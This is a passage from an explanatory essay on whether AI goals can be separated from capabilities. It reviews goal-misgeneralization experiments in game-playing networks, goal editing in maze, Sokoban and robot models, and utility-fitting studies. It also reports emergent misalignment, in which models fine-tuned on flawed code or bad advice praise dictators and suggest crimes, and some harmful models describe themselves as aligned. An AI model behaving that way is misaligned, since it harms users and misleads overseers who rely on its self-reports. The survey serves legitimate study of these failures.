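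Her more technical argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It works like a betting market in which more and more programs take part. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and different versions of the algorithm may give them different probabilities forever. These statements resemble values in that intelligence alone doesn't settle them. But their probabilities also shift during long calculation, as the algorithm makes them consistent with one another. If such statements represented what an agent wants, more thinking would change what it wants.

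This is a good example of how a component could be neither a fixed goal nor a belief that converges on the truth. It is less clear that designers would have to represent goals this way. Taylor also argues, much as lumpenspace does, that a goal such as making paperclips becomes harder to interpret as an agent's basic concepts change.

Nobody has measured how much greater intelligence changes an agent's values. Taylor's "very intuitive" guess is that values are only three degrees away from depending entirely on intelligence, but she says she isn't sure what the number measures. One critic thought the connection between a particular value and a particular belief would almost always be negligible, so treating them as independent was a reasonable simplification. Taylor and the critic may be talking about different things, since many individually negligible connections could still add up.

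### What measurements would settle

Researchers could estimate how much performance a system loses by learning many goals instead of one. They could give similar systems the same amount of training, some on one goal and others on many, and compare them on the goal they share. They could then change the goal and record how much more training each system needs to recover its performance. In the three rooms, the planner needs none, while the policy has to replace nine of its 12 entries.

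Repeating the test with systems of increasing ability would show how steep Millidge's trade-off is for more capable systems. If the retraining needed becomes a smaller fraction of the original training as ability increases, capable systems are becoming easier to redirect. If the fraction stays the same or grows, specialization will probably remain attractive.

The new goals would have to differ from any the systems had already encountered; otherwise, a large collection of stored policies could pass the test. One of Wentworth's readers suggested testing whether an agent can invent new shortcuts when it needs them. An agent that only reuses a few old ones should do much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

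None of this would locate a *final* goal, because a system that follows a new instruction may be doing so as a means to something else. To locate one, researchers would have to find the internal state that seems to represent the final goal, replace it, and check whether the system then uses its abilities to pursue the replacement on many different tasks. *Searching for Search* warns that researchers have no clear definition of search and little idea which algorithms networks learn. The replacement test doesn't require a definition of search, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because the network might have no goal slot or the researchers might have changed the wrong part.

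## What trained networks show about goals and knowledge

Researchers have carried out parts of the replacement test for a goal slot on game-playing networks, a robot controller and language models. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- A system can keep its skill while its goal varies.
- Someone can change the goal by editing it in one place.
- Changing the goal leaves everything else in the system as it was.

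A symbolic planner satisfies all three because people built it that way, but a trained network might satisfy one without the others. Suppose a robot's network has learned to deliver parcels to room C, and in a new building the robot skilfully carries them to the wrong room. The network has kept its skill, but this doesn't show where it stores a goal, or whether it stores one at all. Suppose an engineer then finds that changing a single number in the network sends the robot to room A. The change might also make the robot rougher with parcels, which the engineer would have to check separately.

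### A game player that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the character still ran and jumped competently, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

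The raw scores should be read carefully, because a character that always runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about preventing this failure, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. An agent with the usual training got it only 3.63 percentage points more often, and even that small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that networks were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and adding more of these levels helped further. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Networks needed more variety in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese near the top right-hand corner. The networks kept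 using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

These experiments support the claim that skill can stay the same while the goal varies. Nearly the same training produced one competent player that went for the coin and another that went for the end of the level. But the two goals are very similar, since both require running right and jumping over obstacles. Nobody tried to train an equally skilful player to hunt monsters or guard the starting line, so the experiments cover a tiny part of the range that the orthogonality thesis describes.

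The coin experiments also bear on the dispute about counting goals. Even with 2% of the coins in random places, an astronomical number of rules would fit every training level but fail on other levels. The networks still mostly learned to go for the coin, which supports Belrose and Pope's argument that training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit. When the coin never moved, however, the networks learned to run right, apparently because that was easier. So training can strongly favour a goal other than the one people intended.

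In another of these experiments, the player learned to treat a means as something like an end. It had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the player routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

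Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. They compare two explanations of a player's path, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed rule that no reward explains. In a small grid world, a player that reliably went to the wrong square was goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For a player that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.0674. The definition is compatible with goal reductionism, because a large set of habits would also pass as goal-directed if the habits reliably led to one place.

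The CoinRun network did have one part that might look like a stored goal, a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. These estimates guided the training of the "actor", which chose the moves. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the character ran straight through it in all 114 cases. An engineer who read the network's goal from the critic would have expected the character to stop. This supports Belrose and Pope's argument that an objective inside a system need not be the one the system pursues.

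### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, examined the internal workings of one of the maze networks. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

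The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two paths diverged. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the one from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the walking distance. The network's behaviour therefore looks more like the product of two tendencies whose strength depended on the situation than of one fixed goal line.

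About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers it computes from the picture of the maze) form 128 grids of 16 × 16, or 32,768 numbers. Eleven of the grids tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these grids with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze.

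They scored this control by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These scores are averages per move, not success rates. A network that chose the right move with a probability of 0.647 at each of ten steps would follow the direct path only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

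It is also unclear whether the edits changed a goal. If someone changes the location of a box in STRIPS's world model, the robot will go somewhere else to fetch the box, but its goal line will stay the same. A high number at a grid square may likewise have had the same effect as cheese appearing there. Another edit fits this reading. When the researchers subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with the cheese present and absent, the network often behaved as if the cheese were not there.

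Adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek cheese more. A vector for the top right-hand corner showed the opposite pattern: adding it drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. The study gives partial support to the claim that someone can redirect a network by editing it in one place. It gives little support to the idea that such an edit can adjust how strongly the network pursues a target, and it covers only targets that the network had already learned to pursue.

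### A planner that nobody programmed

Wentworth argued that training might produce a general-purpose search without anyone designing it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found a more limited kind of planning in a network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid and can't pull them, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves, without an explicit world model or a built-in search procedure.

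The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read two predictions from the activations for each square. These were the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the plans became more accurate, as would be expected from a search given more time.

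To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to represent the short route as one the player would never use and the long route as the one it would start on. They counted an edit as successful if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with randomly generated probes.

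| Edit | Success in layer 1 | Success in layer 2 | Success in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random probes, but the difference is large, especially for the box's route in layer 3. This is good evidence that training can produce planning and that researchers can change the resulting plans from inside the network.

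The edits changed how the player reached its final goal but not the goal itself, since the player still put every box on a target. In STRIPS terms, the researchers had changed a subgoal. They did not show that the same search would work for a goal such as keeping every box off the targets, which a symbolic planner could pursue without any change to its rules. The network may have a planner that works only for the goal it was trained on. Even to change the route, the researchers had to mark several squares and renew some of the marks at every step.

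### A prompt as the goal line

A language model can take up many goals without any change to its weights. A user can ask it to summarize a contract and then to translate the contract into Polish. The prompt supplies the goal at runtime, much as a goal line does in STRIPS. This is the best everyday evidence that learning does not always tie a system to one task.

STRIPS receives its goal and its facts as separate inputs, while a prompt mixes them in one stream of text, so a language model has to infer which words state the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as an agent in grid worlds. The model's activations contained a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal. Its performance varied with the difficulty of the task and held up when irrelevant features of the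 world changed, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could bias its behaviour. A formula in STRIPS's world model can't bias the planner this way, even if it closely resembles a goal.

The other difference is that training determines which goals the model accepts and how it pursues them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version, for which developers had removed examples of safety refusals from the training data and rewarded the model for answering every question. The ordinary version could therefore refuse a harmful request that the helpful-only version would answer. Prompting a model is more like making a request to an agent that manages its own goals than like replacing the goal formula in a symbolic planner.

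The helpful-only version, trained to accept more requests, scored 7% on a test of malicious or illegal answers because it gave unrequested dangerous advice in a few narrow areas. Wang and colleagues think this probably came from the training to answer everything. If so, changing which goals the model would accept also changed how it behaved when nobody gave it a harmful goal.

Researchers have also edited a goal inside a network after supplying it. *Editing the Goal* (2026) describes experiments on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler "features", the researchers replaced the features of one goal word with those of a word from a different instruction. In the best case, the robot carried out the other instruction's task in 20 out of 20 attempts. Replacing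 a combination of features worked in cases where replacing a single feature had failed.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to changing a formula in STRIPS, because it redirected the robot and the robot still succeeded. But even this best result, 20 successes in 20 attempts, is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The robot had also already learned the task it switched to, so a large store of learned policies could produce the same result.

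Where the edit is made also seems to matter, since the paper reports limits on how deep in the network someone can still edit the instruction. In earlier work, Grant and colleagues steered features in the part of π0.5 that produces the movements, and this mostly made the robot perform worse instead of switching it to another task. A supplied goal may be easy to separate near the input, where it is still a word, but hard to separate once the network has combined it with what the cameras show.

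### Narrow training with broad effects

A prompt supplies only a temporary goal. Researchers can change a model's more lasting tendencies by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the model became more likely to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

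How often it happened depended on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. So the code can't have been the whole cause, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

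Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, although a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. The researchers took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

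These experiments are the clearest evidence against the claim that changing one goal leaves everything else as it was. Changing a STRIPS goal from "parcel in C" to "parcel in A" doesn't give the planner other new goals, such as harming people. But the experiments mostly show that a model's aims are connected *with one another*. They are weaker evidence on whether aims are mixed with knowledge, since a model that suggests a Ponzi scheme as a source of quick money must still know what a Ponzi scheme is.

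Some models may also have become less capable. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), recent work has found that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, and that the measured rate varies considerably when different judges score the same answers. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The effect can be reproduced, but its size and permanence depend on details of the data unrelated to goals.

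### Characters that the model already knew

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters a model learns to imitate when it first trains on large amounts of text. Some of these characters are villains who give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate the villains, because imitating them makes the training answers more likely, and the model then imitates their other behaviour too.

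To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and strengthened each of them in the original model. Of the ten features that affected misalignment most, the strongest was one they called the "toxic persona", which was normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

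A feature that can turn a model's behavior from good to bad and back looks somewhat like a goal slot, but a STRIPS slot takes any formula in the language, while this feature makes the model more or less like one sort of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Nobody has shown that such a feature could make a model pursue a goal that no familiar character has, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

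More than one feature also affects the misaligned conduct. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that fine-tuning had weakened. Strengthening some of these again could realign a misaligned model, but weakening them in the original model often did little to misalign it. The maze network's vectors had a similar asymmetry.

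The parts of a model's character also don't have to change together. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. Someone who tried to learn the models' goals by asking about them would have been wrong about the second group.

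### Trying to remove the change

If training stored its effect in one place, an engineer should be able to delete that effect and keep whatever else the model had learned. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on good health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. But by the end of retraining, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. It had lost most of its general misalignment but kept part of its habit of writing insecure code.

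Nadaf tried to isolate the change more precisely in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read identical answers, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The differences in its activations gave him a small set of directions, a "persona subspace". He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while blocking this subspace. The share of misaligned answers was zero, compared with 27.7% without blocking and 27.5% when he blocked a random subspace of the same size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

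Blocking the subspace also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach: its score fell from 0.902 to 0. This suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject and being broadly malicious depend on the same thing. Nadaf warns that the test can't establish this. He measured both on the same scale of good and bad answers, so anything that improved the answers in general would have lowered both scores.

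Intervening after the harmful training worked much less well. Removing the subspace from the activations as the model wrote its answers eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the model's weights failed. In one, Nadaf cleared the subspace from the relevant part of the model and then measured the persona direction again. About 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had just cleared, and steering the model internally at the same strength as before brought the misalignment back. The component he could identify made up only 0.3% of what fine-tuning had changed.

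These results favour the view that a learned tendency is spread through a network even when a few directions can control it, but they come from one researcher and one model. Versions of that model fine-tuned on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while versions fine-tuned on insecure code presented as teaching material did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so conclusions about one model may not carry over to another.

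One possible reason for the spread is that a broad change is easier to learn. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterward. If both findings hold up, the result of changing one aim depends on what the model already associates with it. A designer could perhaps still produce a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise harmless, but would have to work against those associations.

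### Utilities that fit a model's choices

The experiments so far change a goal and observe what follows. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to estimate the probability of each choice.

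They then fitted a utility function to the choices. In their method, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

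Larger models had more definite preferences and were less likely to contradict themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would form such cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They also report that bringing one model's utilities closer to those of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including in new situations.

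This is good evidence that a model's stated preferences aren't just noise. It doesn't show that the model has a goal slot, because the fitted function may only summarise its choices. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models represent utilities internally. To show that such a representation guides behaviour, researchers would have to edit it and watch what the model does, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban plans.

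Choices that seem to fit a single utility function may also come from several. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model's repeated choices combine several rankings. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes as x, y, z on 70% of occasions and as z, y, x on the other 30%. It will prefer x to y, y to z and x to z 70% of the time each, so its majority choices contain no cycle, and a single ranking seems to describe them. But if one utility function with equal variances had produced the first two figures, the third would be about 85%, because x and z are further apart in utility. The frequencies can therefore reveal a mixture that a test for cycles would miss. On this account, the model may have no single set of values to replace.

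Models can be inconsistent about amounts, too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that someone would pay $200 for one flight and $150 for another, it should also estimate that $50 would make up for getting the second instead of the first. The models' answers were far from consistent in this way. The study concerns a user's preferences rather than the model's own, and it asks for amounts where Mazeika and colleagues asked for choices, so it doesn't directly contradict their work. But it shows that a model can give numbers that look like utilities even when no single utility function fits them.

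The most direct challenge comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which accepts that the fitted utilities are coherent. It repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers set aside, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. The researchers then used the rankings from these utilities in behavioural experiments and found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. If a model ranks outcomes consistently but doesn't work harder for the ones it ranks higher, its ranking isn't functioning as a final goal. Replacing the ranking might then change the model's answers to questions about preferences without changing what it tries to achieve.
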